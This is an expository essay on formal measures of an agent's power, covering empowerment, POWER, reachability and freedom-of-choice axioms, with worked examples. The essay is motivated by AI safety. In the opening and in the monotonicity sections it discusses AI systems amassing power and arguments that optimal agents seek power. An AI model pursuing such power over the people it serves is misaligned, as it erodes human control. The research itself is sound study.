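# What a Formal Measure of Power Should Satisfy: Requirements, Counterexamples and Whether They Can Be Met Together

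## What a formal measure of power is and the three main kinds

A formal measure of power is a rule that takes a description of an agent's situation and returns a number, which is higher when the agent has more power. The agent may be a person, a company, a committee member or a piece of software. The description lists the agent's possible actions and their consequences. We can use the measure to check whether a merger, a new law or a software change gave someone more power, and how much more.

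Political scientists have long used measures of this kind to compare voting rules, because a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to that member's influence. Economists use related ones to rank sets of opportunities by the freedom of choice they offer. Much of the recent work comes from AI safety. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) name two tasks that need a measure of power: recognising an AI system that is amassing power, and tracking the power people retain as AI systems spread through social institutions, since people can lose control through many transfers that each look unremarkable.

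People who propose such measures usually defend them by the axiomatic method. They state a requirement that any acceptable measure must meet, then look for a case, preferably a very small one, in which a given formula violates it. If they find one, they can repair the formula or decide that the requirement was too strong. *Empowerment*, a 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, contains a short example. The simplest measure of an agent's control is the number of actions it can perform. This measure counts turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right as two actions, even if all that matters is which page lies open afterwards. Counting results instead would fix this, but then we have to decide which results count, because the two movements feel different to the reader and in that sense have different results. Klyubin and colleagues count only what the agent itself perceives.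 The repaired measure therefore leaves out a patient's ability to make a particular neuron fire at will if the patient never perceives any effect of this, even if a neurosurgeon can observe it.

One can also start with a list of requirements and derive the formula that satisfies them, as Heitzig and Potham (2026) did for their measure of individual power in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

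### States, goals and options

Nearly all the formulas use the same model, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. How the agent reached the present state does not affect these probabilities. For a traveller on a road network, for example, the states are the places and the actions are the roads out of each place. A policy assigns an action to each state.

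A goal is represented by a reward function $R$, which assigns a number to every state. The agent receives that number as a reward at each step it spends in the state. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy for the goal $R$ is the expected sum of the discounted rewards.

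*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) sets out a second vocabulary, which comes from decision theory. An agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. A strategy fixes what the agent does at every choice. Each strategy yields a lottery, a probability distribution over the outcomes, and the agent's option set is the set of lotteries from all its available strategies. A Markov decision process fits the same scheme if we treat whole future paths as the outcomes.

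Comparing option sets gives a ranking of power without any formula. If one agent can bring about every lottery that another can, and more, it is natural to say that it has at least as much power. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a version of this ranking for Markov decision processes, where one situation contains all the options of another exactly when the agent could do at least as well in the first for every possible goal. But in most pairs of option sets, neither contains the other. Oberman's example is a wealthy person who is housebound and a poor person who can move about freely. Each can do things that the other cannot, so containment leaves them unranked. Tarsney reaches the same limit by a different route and concludes that option sets often cannot be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. A numerical measure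 ranks every pair, so it needs a further basis for ranking the pairs that containment does not, and the three main kinds of measure use different ones.

### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a single quantity that could guide any organism, whatever its body and surroundings. They saw sugar around a bacterium, rank in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account as forms of one thing, the potential to influence what happens next. To measure this potential, they used information theory, the mathematical study of communication. They treated an agent's actions as a signal sent into the world and asked how much of the signal reaches the agent's sensors some steps later.

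The calculation needs two ingredients. Entropy, written $H$, is the average uncertainty about a variable in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For actions $A$ and later states $S$,

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A).$$

The first term says how varied the later states are. The second says how much of that variety remains once the actions are known, which is the part due to chance. The difference is the variety that the agent's own choices account for. It depends on how often the agent picks each action, so Klyubin and colleagues take the largest value that any pattern of choices could produce, a quantity that information theorists call channel capacity. The $n$-step empowerment of a state $s$ is

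$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s),$$

where $S_n$ is what the agent senses after $n$ actions. If the agent can see the whole state, $S_n$ is simply the state it ends up in.

A lamp has one button for on and one for off. If both buttons always work, one-step empowerment is 1 bit. If each produces the wrong result one time in ten, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits, and if each is wrong half the time, it is zero, although there are still two buttons and two states of the lamp. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when actions have no random effects, the second term of the formula vanishes. The agent then does best by spreading its choices evenly over the states it can reach, and empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of those states. The paper's example is a maze in which an agent can step in four directions or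 stay put. On an open grid, five such actions can end in any of 61 cells, so empowerment is about 5.9 bits. In the corner of a large walled field, only 21 cells are within range, so it is about 4.4 bits.

The maximum in the formula is used to score the state. An agent with high empowerment need not act on it or make choices in the pattern that attains the maximum. In the usual version, the agent commits to its $n$ actions in advance, without observing what happens along the way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a less restrictive variant, in which later actions may respond to earlier events and the whole path counts, not just the endpoint.

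These definitions don't mention goals. Salge and colleagues regard this as a strength, since one can compute an agent's empowerment without specifying its goals. Heitzig and Potham object that the ability to attain goals is arguably a key part of what power means, and that a number of bits has no clear interpretation in terms of that ability.

### Attainable utility and POWER

The second kind of measure starts from goals. The attainable utility of a goal $R$ in a state $s$ is the value of the best policy for that goal:

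$$V^*_R(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right], \qquad s_0 = s.$$

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, introduced the term to help prevent damage that a designer forgets to rule out, such as a robot wedging a box into a corner on its way across a room. They penalized the robot in proportion to how much an action changed its attainable utility for each of several auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. In small grid worlds, the penalty often prevented such damage, even with as few as five random auxiliary goals. Turner had no formal explanation for this at the time. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, he said he wrote his next paper to find out what about the structure of the world explains it.

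*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) takes power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. The obvious formula is the average attainable utility over a distribution of goals. Somebody has to choose that distribution, and the results can depend heavily on it.

Turner and colleagues found two faults in the plain average. It credits the agent with the reward of the state it already occupies, over which it has no control. A passenger whose train happens to be passing a fine view would gain power from the view. The average also grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Consider a dead end, a state the agent can never leave, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average attainable utility there is 5 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$, though the agent can do nothing at all in either case. The definition of POWER, which the paper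 sets in capitals to keep it apart from the ordinary word, corrects both:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the present step. The remaining steps have weights $\gamma, \gamma^2, \gamma^3$ and so on, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and the factor in front is the inverse of that sum. The result is a weighted average of reward per step, from the next step onwards, for an agent that learns its goal and then pursues it perfectly. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the same reasons for the subtraction and the factor in plain terms. The dead end now scores 1/2 at every discount rate.

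The two corrections have limited effect. If every state's reward comes from the same distribution, subtracting $R(s)$ takes the same expected amount from every state, so it doesn't change their ranking at a given discount rate. The subtraction matters only when the goal distribution favours some states over others. Even then, it removes only the luck of a single step. An agent permanently stuck in a favoured state keeps collecting that state's reward, so its POWER stays high. Oberman asks that a measure track steering rather than luck, and rejects POWER partly for this reason.

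### Reachability

The third kind asks which states an agent can get to, how surely and how soon. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$\mathrm{Reach}(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the policy $\pi$ takes to arrive, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount rate for arrivals. A town three sure steps away has reachability 0.729 when $\gamma_r = 0.9$. A town the traveller can never get to has reachability 0, and every state reaches itself with value 1. With $\gamma_r = 1$ delay no longer matters, and the formula gives the highest probability of ever arriving. To turn this into a measure of power one adds up, or averages, the reachability of all states. If nothing happens by chance and delay does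 not matter, the sum is a plain count of the states within reach.

This measure also began as a penalty on side effects. Earlier penalties depended only on whether the agent could still return to a baseline state, such as its starting state. It can't return after any irreversible act, so a robot that broke one vase received the same penalty as a robot that broke a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead compared how reachable every state was with how reachable it would have been from the baseline state, and averaged the reductions.

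Reachability and attainable utility are closely related. If a goal gives a reward of 1 on the first arrival at $y$ and nothing otherwise, its attainable utility is the reachability of $y$, and Krakovna and colleagues accordingly describe attainable utility as a generalisation of their measure under certain conditions. Empowerment differs from both because it counts only what depends on the agent's choices. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) emphasises this difference. Suppose an AI assistant weakens the influence of a bystander's actions but leaves the same states accessible, with other agents now bringing them about. According to that paper, measures based on reachability would not change, while the bystander's empowerment would fall. This is true of a yes-or-no count of accessible states, but not always of the discounted formula, which also falls whenever the new arrangement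 makes an arrival slower or less certain.

### Where the three agree

The choice of formula hardly matters in one situation. A traveller stands at a crossroads with $k$ roads. Each road leads with certainty, in one step, to a different town, and a traveller who enters a town never leaves.

Empowerment is $\log_2 k$ bits, because the world contains no chance and there are $k$ places to end up. For POWER, let the reward of each town be an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The best policy goes to the town with the highest reward and collects it at every later step. Once the present reward is gone and the scaling factor has done its work, what remains is exactly the highest of the $k$ rewards. The probability that all $k$ draws lie below a number $x$ is $x^k$, so the expected highest draw is

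$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^k)\,dx = 1 - \frac{1}{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

Excluding the crossroads, there are $k$ reachable states. Discounted reachability multiplies this count by $\gamma_r$, since every town is one step away. Heitzig and Potham's individual power is also $\log_2 k$ for someone who can attain any one of $k$ goals with certainty.

| Roads ($k$) | Empowerment (bits) | POWER | Reachable states |
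|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.89 | 8 |

All three columns rise with $k$, so the formulas rank any two such crossroads alike, though they differ over how much each extra road adds. Their rankings can differ only when something other than $k$ changes. If the roads are replaced by a ferry that lands at one of the $k$ towns at random, whatever the passenger does, a yes-or-no count stays at $k$ because every town is still a possible destination. Empowerment drops to zero, and POWER drops to 1/2, the expected reward of a town the passenger did not choose. If the towns are instead stopovers on the way to a single terminus where every journey ends, one-step empowerment is still $\log_2 k$ and the count goes up by one. But POWER falls towards 1/2 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because nearly all the reward now comes from a place the traveller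 cannot avoid.

Beyond the crossroads example, different authors set different requirements for a measure. Extra options should never lower power, and on a stricter view genuinely new options should always raise it, by a sensible amount. A sure outcome should count for more than a gamble. The measure should not require knowledge of the agent's goal, or its rankings should at least hold for most goals. It should not change when the same states are described more finely or more coarsely, and its rankings should not reverse when the horizon or discount rate changes. It should allow for agents that plan imperfectly and count power that an agent holds but does not use. In a voting body, a member who gains votes should not lose power.

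## Adding options should not reduce power

Weak monotonicity requires that a situation give the agent at least as much power as another if it offers all the same options. Strict monotonicity also requires any new option to increase power. Economists have debated both conditions as requirements on freedom of choice. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call the weak condition uncontroversial and expect any sensible ranking to satisfy it, but they report disagreement about the strict one. Some economists hold that every additional alternative adds freedom, however bad it is. Others count only alternatives that would be best under at least one preference in a reference set, such as all the preferences a reasonable person might have.

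The second view suggests counting an option as "genuinely new" if it serves at least one possible goal strictly better than anything the agent could already do. A second switch wired to the same lamp is not new, and neither is tossing a coin to decide between two existing options.

### Inclusion and interiority

Tarsney calls the ranking of option sets by containment "inclusion" and adds a stricter relation, "interiority". One situation ranks above another by interiority if its option set contains the other's and the smaller set does not touch the larger set's boundary, so the agent's options have expanded in every direction.

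A fairground game shows the difference. A player spins one of two wheels to win a red, green or blue prize. The red wheel gives the three prizes with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the green wheel gives them with probabilities (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Each lottery over the prizes is a point in a triangle whose corners are the sure prizes. The player may also choose a wheel at random, with any probabilities, so the option set is the whole line segment between the two wheels' points. The fair then adds a third wheel with probabilities (0.45, 0.43, 0.12). Blue has probability 0.1 everywhere on the segment, so the new point lies off it, and the option set grows into a thin triangle. This is an enlargement by inclusion only, because the old segment is one edge of the new triangle.

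Tarsney proves that any such enlargement is strictly better for some goal. An option set is convex, which means that it contains every mixture of its members. If a new lottery lies outside a convex set that includes its boundary, a straight line can separate the two, or a hyperplane if there are more than three outcomes. The direction perpendicular to that line assigns a number to each outcome. With these numbers as a goal's utilities, the new lottery has a higher expected utility than every old one. For example, adding the third wheel raises the best expected utility from 0.10 to 0.12 for the goal that assigns 1 to blue and 0 to the other prizes. Because the margin is 0.02, the third wheel remains the best choice if we change each of the three utilities by less than 0.01. The enlargement is therefore better for a set of goals with nonzero volume, and it is worse for no goal because all the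 old lotteries remain available.

The result is stronger if the old set of lotteries lies strictly inside the new one. The agent can then take its best old lottery and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so it does better under every goal except complete indifference. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money or energy may come close to having this effect, if they help with whatever the agent wants.

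In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow doubts that results of this kind are very informative. If we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without drawbacks, then more power is useful by definition, but only in the sense that birthday candles with no drawbacks are useful. Tarsney replies that the results are informative even though their proofs are elementary. They imply that agents may make sacrifices or take risks to gain power. Whatever its goal, an agent that is not indifferent will accept some small enough chance of a bad outcome in exchange for an option set that contains its present one in the interior. The results also cover more specific advantages. Free information never shrinks an option set, since the agent can ignore what it learns, and a living agent can usually get whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing.

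The weak condition is close to trivial as a test of formulas, but two of the three main measures fail the strict one.

### Why all three measures pass the weak form

Each measure contains a maximum, and enlarging the set over which a maximum is taken cannot lower it. A new option leaves the old policies available, so attainable utility cannot fall for any goal, and neither can POWER. The same holds for the reachability of each state and for the sum over states. Empowerment is a maximum over patterns of choice, and every old pattern remains available because the agent can ignore the new action. These results assume that the agent finds the best policy, since extra options can harm an agent that plans badly.

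For empowerment, there is a second formula that shows more:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;S) \;=\; \min_{q}\,\max_{a}\, D(p_a \,\|\, q), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log_2\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

Here $p_a$ is the lottery that action $a$ produces, and $q$ is any single lottery over the same results. The divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$ measures in bits how poor a forecast $q$ is when the true probabilities are $p$, and is zero when the two are equal. Suppose an observer must publish one forecast before learning which action the agent will take. The agent picks the action whose lottery diverges most from the forecast, and the observer chooses the forecast that minimizes this largest divergence. The resulting minimum is the agent's empowerment. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credits the result to Gallager and Ryabko and describes this capacity as a kind of radius of the set of lotteries.

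The divergence of a mixture from $q$ is never greater than the largest divergence among the lotteries being mixed. Adding mixtures or duplicates of existing options therefore leaves the formula's value unchanged, and empowerment depends only on the convex hull of the available lotteries (the lotteries together with all their mixtures). This hull is exactly Tarsney's option set, so in a one-step choice empowerment respects inclusion and does not count duplicates or mixtures as new options.

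### Empowerment can ignore a genuinely new option

Capacity also ignores some options that are new in substance. In *On the Search Algorithm for the Output Distribution that Achieves the Channel Capacity*, Nakagawa, Watabe and Sabu (2016) compare calculating capacity to finding the smallest circle that encloses a set of points. If three points form an obtuse triangle, the circle passes through the two ends of the longest side, and the third point lies strictly inside it. We can move that point outwards some distance without changing the circle. The corresponding rule for capacity is that all actions in use have the same divergence from $q$, and no unused action has a greater one.

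With only the red and green wheels, the best pattern uses each half the time, which gives $q = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10)$. For the red wheel,

$$D = 0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.45} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.45} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.447,$$

and by symmetry the green wheel has the same divergence. Empowerment is therefore about 0.447 bits. The added wheel, (0.45, 0.43, 0.12), has a divergence from $q$ of only about 0.003 bits. It stays unused and empowerment stays at 0.447, although a player who wants the blue prize now has a better chance of getting it.

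Larger improvements can also leave empowerment unchanged. Adding a wheel with probabilities (0.305, 0.305, 0.39) almost quadruples the best chance of winning blue, but empowerment does not change because the wheel's divergence is about 0.42 bits, still below 0.447.

The table gives the results for this wheel and two others, each added separately to the original pair. In the POWER calculation, the player keeps the prize forever, and the rewards are independent and uniform, as in the crossroads example. Reachability is the sum of the player's highest possible probabilities of obtaining each prize, without discounting.

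| Wheel added (red, green, blue) | Empowerment (bits) | POWER | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.447 | 0.6167 | 1.70 |
| (0.45, 0.43, 0.12) | 0.447 | 0.6168 | 1.72 |
| (0.305, 0.305, 0.39) | 0.447 | 0.6308 | 1.99 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.447 | 0.6188 | 1.70 |

The same gap appears in research on machine learning. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) studies methods that train an agent before it has a task, by finding a set of behaviours that maximises mutual information with the states visited. The paper represents each policy by the share of discounted time it spends in each state. The achievable points form a convex solid, and every corner is the best policy for some reward function. The methods place positive probability only on corners, but they leave many corners out. Under a mild regularity condition, the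 number of distinct behaviours cannot exceed the number of states, and one of the paper's examples has three states but yields only two behaviours. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With ten states and four actions, there can be over a million corners, and at most ten receive any weight. Removing a corner with zero weight would not change the maximum mutual information, even though that corner is the best policy for some reward function.

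Empowerment passes the weak test because the agent may give an option zero weight, but this also causes the failure, which makes the cause hard to remove. If we instead made the agent use every wheel equally often, the mutual information with the red and green wheels would still be 0.447 bits. Adding the (0.45, 0.43, 0.12) wheel would lower it to about 0.299, so an extra option would reduce measured power. We could also add a small multiple of POWER to empowerment. The sum would be strictly monotone whenever POWER is, but we would have to choose a goal distribution, which empowerment was meant to avoid.

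Empowerment does satisfy a milder condition. In a one-step choice, it always rises when the new option set contains the old one in its interior. The divergence from a fixed $q$ is convex, and it is not constant over the new set because it is zero at $q$ and positive elsewhere. It therefore cannot reach its maximum at an interior point, so some lottery in the new set is further from the old $q$ than any lottery in the old set. Summed reachability and POWER also satisfy this condition. If we care mainly about broad gains, such as a general increase in resources, failing the stricter condition may matter little. It matters more if someone acquires one specific new capacity.

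### Reachability and POWER under the strict form

Reachability passes on the two wheels that improve the chance of blue but fails on the last row of the table. The wheel there, with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0), does not raise the highest chance of any single prize, but it lets a player who dislikes blue avoid it for certain, where before the highest chance of avoiding it was 0.9. Reachability misses this improvement because it adds up the chances of single states and leaves out the ability to avoid one. Tarsney mentions a measure that would include this ability by averaging, over every possible set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent can give that set. That measure still covers only all-or-nothing goals, so an option can help an agent that values red at 1, green at one half and blue at 0 without raising the highest probability of any set.

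POWER rises in every row, but this depends on the goal distribution. Tarsney's argument shows that a new option benefits a region of goals. If the distribution gives every such region positive probability, the average must go up. Mathematicians call this property full support, and independent uniform rewards have it. If the distribution excludes a region, we can construct an option that helps only goals in that region and leaves POWER unchanged. For instance, if blue always has a reward of zero, adding the (0.45, 0.43, 0.12) wheel does not raise POWER. In an extreme case from Turner and colleagues, the only possible goal is to be in a dead end, so the dead end has maximal POWER.

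A distribution with full support over state rewards also leaves out goals that depend on the pattern of a whole path. Suppose a traveller who had no memory gains the ability to remember, so she can now turn left on her first visit to a crossroads and right on her second. She can follow more paths than before, and can alternate between two towns on purpose. But for every reward function on states, some memoryless policy was already optimal, so no attainable utility rises and POWER stays the same. POWER is strictly monotone in how often the agent can visit each state, but not in everything the agent can do.

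Empowerment can also miss differences in the available paths. Turner and colleagues show this in an appendix by comparing two environments in which an agent passes through an intermediate state on its way to a later one. In a simplified version, a traveller passes through one of two stops on the way to one of two towns. In the restricted environment, the left stop leads only to the left town and the right stop only to the right town. In the flexible one, either stop leads to either town. Empowerment is 1 bit in both environments at every horizon, because the traveller can reach two stops in one step and two towns in any larger number of steps. But a traveller who wants to see the left stop and then live in the right town can do so only in the flexible environment. With uniform rewards and $\gamma = 0.5$, POWER is about 0.617 in the restricted environment and 0.667 in the flexible one.

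Turner and colleagues suggest measuring the capacity between the agent's actions and the whole path that follows as a possible repair. The flexible environment then scores 2 bits and the restricted one still scores 1. The change doesn't help with the wheels, where the path is a single step. It also counts two streets to the same shop as two different results, which raises the question of how much each extra option should add.

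### When other people react

So far, adding an option has changed nothing else, but in dealings with other people it often does. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argues that a negotiator can gain by giving options up. A buyer values a house at $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can accept $16,000 or keep the house. Cancelling the bet would give the buyer back the option of paying more without a penalty, and he might end up paying $19,000.

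Schelling adds that the tactic works only if the seller can see the commitment and the buyer cannot escape it. If the bet is secret, the buyer merely gives up flexibility, and a seller who can find the third party may pay a modest sum to have the buyer released. Similar commitments are common. Union leaders, for example, stir up their members before wage talks to show management that the leaders cannot settle for less. The idea had a lasting influence on game theory. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, notes that Harsanyi and Selten credited Schelling with first pointing out the strategic importance of being able or unable to commit.

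The house sale refutes the everyday version of the requirement, that a person with more permitted moves has at least as much power, but it does not refute the mathematical version. In a Markov decision process, the seller's behaviour is part of the transition probabilities, and cancelling the bet changes that behaviour. Suppose the seller holds out for $19,000 when the buyer is free. The free buyer can then buy the house for $19,000 or go without it, and the committed buyer can buy it for $16,000 or go without it. Neither option set contains the other, so monotonicity does not apply. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, although the committed buyer is $3,000 better off. Monotonicity is plausible only for options over outcomes, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed.

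Gallow gives other cases in which this assumption fails. Having a larger menu than other people can provoke resentment and competition. Even free information can be harmful when someone has predicted how the agent will respond to it. In one of Gallow's examples, a reliable predictor has given an agent 100 paperclips if it foresaw that the agent would later hand over one. An agent that learns the prediction beforehand has no reason to hand anything over. The predictor foresees this, so the agent ends up with nothing. If the agent gives up 90 paperclips to remain ignorant, it will hand over the one paperclip and finish with 9. This assumes the agent cannot bind itself to a plan. An agent that can will refuse to give up the 90, hand over the one paperclip and keep 99. Tarsney's point that information never shrinks an option set holds only if the predictor's earlier decision does not depend on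 whether the agent will be informed.

Holding other people's behaviour fixed also has odd results. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them asked for something else, the others would agree. Each can therefore bring about any pizza with certainty, so they all have absolute power over the order at the same time. Once two of them want different toppings and neither will give way, at least one no longer has that power, even if the menu is the same.

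## How much an extra option should add

Monotonicity determines only the direction in which a new option can change the measure. It leaves open whether a second road out of town adds more than a ninth road, and whether a second car adds as much as a train ticket. Economists were working on such questions long before anyone proposed empowerment or POWER. They rank opportunity sets, which are lists of alternatives from which a person picks one and receives it for certain.

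### Three axioms that force counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, propose three axioms:

- All sets with a single option offer equal freedom, because a person with one option has no choice at all.
- Two options together offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or taking a shared option away from both, leaves their ranking unchanged. This axiom is called independence.

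The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms is the one that counts options, though each axiom sounds mild. Suppose there are four ways of getting to work: a train, a bus, a blue car and a red car. By the first axiom, the train alone and the blue car alone offer equal freedom. If we add the red car to both, independence makes {train, red car} equal to {blue car, red car}. The red car alone also equals the bus alone, so adding the blue car to each makes {blue car, red car} equal to {blue car, bus}. Similar steps show that all pairs offer equal freedom, and then that all sets of the same size do. By the second axiom, the train and the red car together offer more freedom than the train alone. Adding the bus to both sides shows that three options offer more than two, and the same step extends this to larger sets.

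Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle". Van Hees's *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (2004) reports that they regarded the theorem as a sort of impossibility result, showing that at least one of the axioms must be rejected.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, looks for the axiom responsible by weakening the others. Under the first half of independence, a set that offers at least as much freedom as another must still do so after both gain the same option. Foster accepts this half as basic to the idea of freedom but finds the other half, about removing options, too restrictive. If we keep only the first half and let a second option leave freedom unchanged, a few more rankings become possible, in which freedom depends on the number of options up to some ceiling and any beyond it add nothing. None of these rankings depends on what the options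 are, so Foster traces the result mainly to the first axiom.

### Near-duplicates and worthless options

In Pattanaik and Xu's own counterexample, counting options implies that a choice between a blue car and a red car offers as much freedom as a choice between a train and a red car, which seems plainly wrong. They blame the independence axiom, because it ignores whether the new option resembles one already in the set.

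Another example challenges the second axiom. A person has twelve equally good options and gains a thirteenth, which is to be beheaded at dawn. If freedom is measured by counting options, this person is now freer. *Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences* (Potoms and Lauwers, 2012) credits the example to Sen and quotes a later paper in which Pattanaik and Xu concede that such an option would not normally increase anyone's freedom.

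In *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*, a reply to Pattanaik and Xu in the same journal issue, Sen held that we cannot judge how much freedom a set of options offers without asking how the person values those options. Foster adapts an illustration from Sen in which a set of three options that are "great", "terrific" and "wonderful" has the same number of options as a set whose options are "bad", "awful" and "dismal".

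The simplest way to bring in preferences is to rank each set by its best option, but this gives no value to choice itself. Gekker and Piggins (2009), in *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse*, describe a diner who likes steak best. This rule ranks a menu of only steak above a menu of monkfish, lamb, risotto and salad.

The rule also makes freedom depend on preferences that the loss of freedom may have shaped. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) gives the example of Bob, who wants to be a doctor rather than a farmer. A new government closes the medical schools, and Bob comes to prefer farming. Judged by his new preferences, he has lost nothing. Using all the preferences a reasonable person might have is meant to avoid this, but Costella points out that people disagree about what counts as reasonable.

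### Weighing how different the options are

One reply to the counterexamples keeps preferences out and gives more weight to options that differ from one another. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, compares sets by their range instead of their size. Van Hees objects that if people may express only the most left-wing and the most right-wing opinion, the range is as wide as if they may also express everything in between, so both situations rank as equally free. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, derive a similar rule from three axioms. It ranks a set by how dissimilar its two most dissimilar members are. Under this rule, walking and taking a train offer as much diversity as walking, cycling, driving and taking a train, which they acknowledge as the rule's main weakness.

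Van Hees tries to repair independence instead. Under the new version, when two sets offer equal freedom and both gain the same option, the set that was further from the option gains more freedom. If the distances are equal, the sets still offer equal freedom. A set that already offered more freedom than the other continues to do so as long as the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set. The natural way to measure an option's distance from a set is to take its distance from the set's nearest member.

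Holidays that differ only in length can produce a contradiction. A one-week holiday and a four-week holiday, each as the only option, offer equal freedom. If both sets gain a three-week holiday, it adds more to the first set, because it is two weeks from the one-week holiday and only one week from the four-week holiday. So {1, 3} offers more freedom than {3, 4}. If both then gain a two-week holiday, it is one week from the nearest member of each set, so {1, 2, 3} offers more freedom than {2, 3, 4}. But if the two-week holiday is added first, {2, 4} offers more freedom than {1, 2}, and adding the three-week holiday then ranks {2, 3, 4} above {1, 2, 3}, which reverses the earlier result.

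Using the distance to the furthest member, or a mixture of the nearest and furthest distances, also leads to contradictions. Adding up the distances to all members gives a consistent ranking but overrates near-copies. If the options are holidays of 7 and 21 days, a 6-day holiday has a total distance of 1 + 15 = 16 and a 14-day holiday has 7 + 7 = 14, so the 6-day holiday adds more, even though it is almost the same as the 7-day one. Van Hees proves that a rule against rewarding near-copies in this way conflicts with using total distance to decide which new option adds more.

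One way to avoid the problem is to weaken the independence condition. Another, due to Nehring and Puppe, is to describe each option by its attributes and give every attribute a weight. A set's diversity is then the total weight of the attributes present in it, with each attribute counted once however many options share it. A second car adds little, because it shares nearly all its attributes with the first. But somebody has to choose the attributes and weights. Some philosophers also doubt that similarity is relevant to freedom at all. Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, suggests that part of the dispute comes from confusing freedom with freedom of choice.

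### The expected best choice

The other reply explains why options that a person never takes can still be valuable. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers someone who picks a set now and an item from it later. For this person, a set is at least as good as any of its subsets, and two sets combined may be strictly better than either one. Kreps shows that such a person chooses as if uncertain about their future tastes. For example, a diner has a use for a fish course on tomorrow's menu unless they are sure to want steak.

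The theorem also needs a condition that Nehring and Puppe (1999) state in *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, which is that an option that adds value to a set must also add value to every smaller set within it. They point out that the value of a new option will then usually depend on what the set already contains, and they doubt that context-free conditions like independence help much in ranking opportunities.

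In a 1995 note on freedom and flexibility, Arrow turned this idea into a measure of freedom. As Foster presents it, the person may turn out to have any of several utility functions $u_j$, with probabilities $p_j$, and learns which one before picking from the set $A$. The freedom offered by $A$ is

$$F(A) = \sum_j p_j \,\max_{a \in A} u_j(a).$$

POWER has the same form. The reward of the present state is the same whatever the agent does next, so we can move the subtraction inside the maximum and write

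$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \mathbb{E}_R\left[\max_\pi u_R(\pi)\right], \qquad u_R(\pi) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\right].$$

Policies replace the options, and the goal distribution replaces Arrow's probabilities. The order of events also matches, since the agent learns its goal before it acts. If it had to choose a road before learning its goal, extra roads would not help it, because every town at the crossroads has the same expected reward.

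The formula also determines how the value of a new option $x$ changes as the set grows. For a single goal $u$, adding $x$ to $A$ raises the best available utility by

$$\max\left(0,\; u(x) - \max_{a \in A} u(a)\right).$$

When $A$ is larger, its best option is at least as good, so adding $x$ gains the same amount or less. This is true for each goal and therefore for any average over goals. At the crossroads, for instance, POWER is 1/2 with one road, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three, so the second road adds 1/6 and the third only 1/12.

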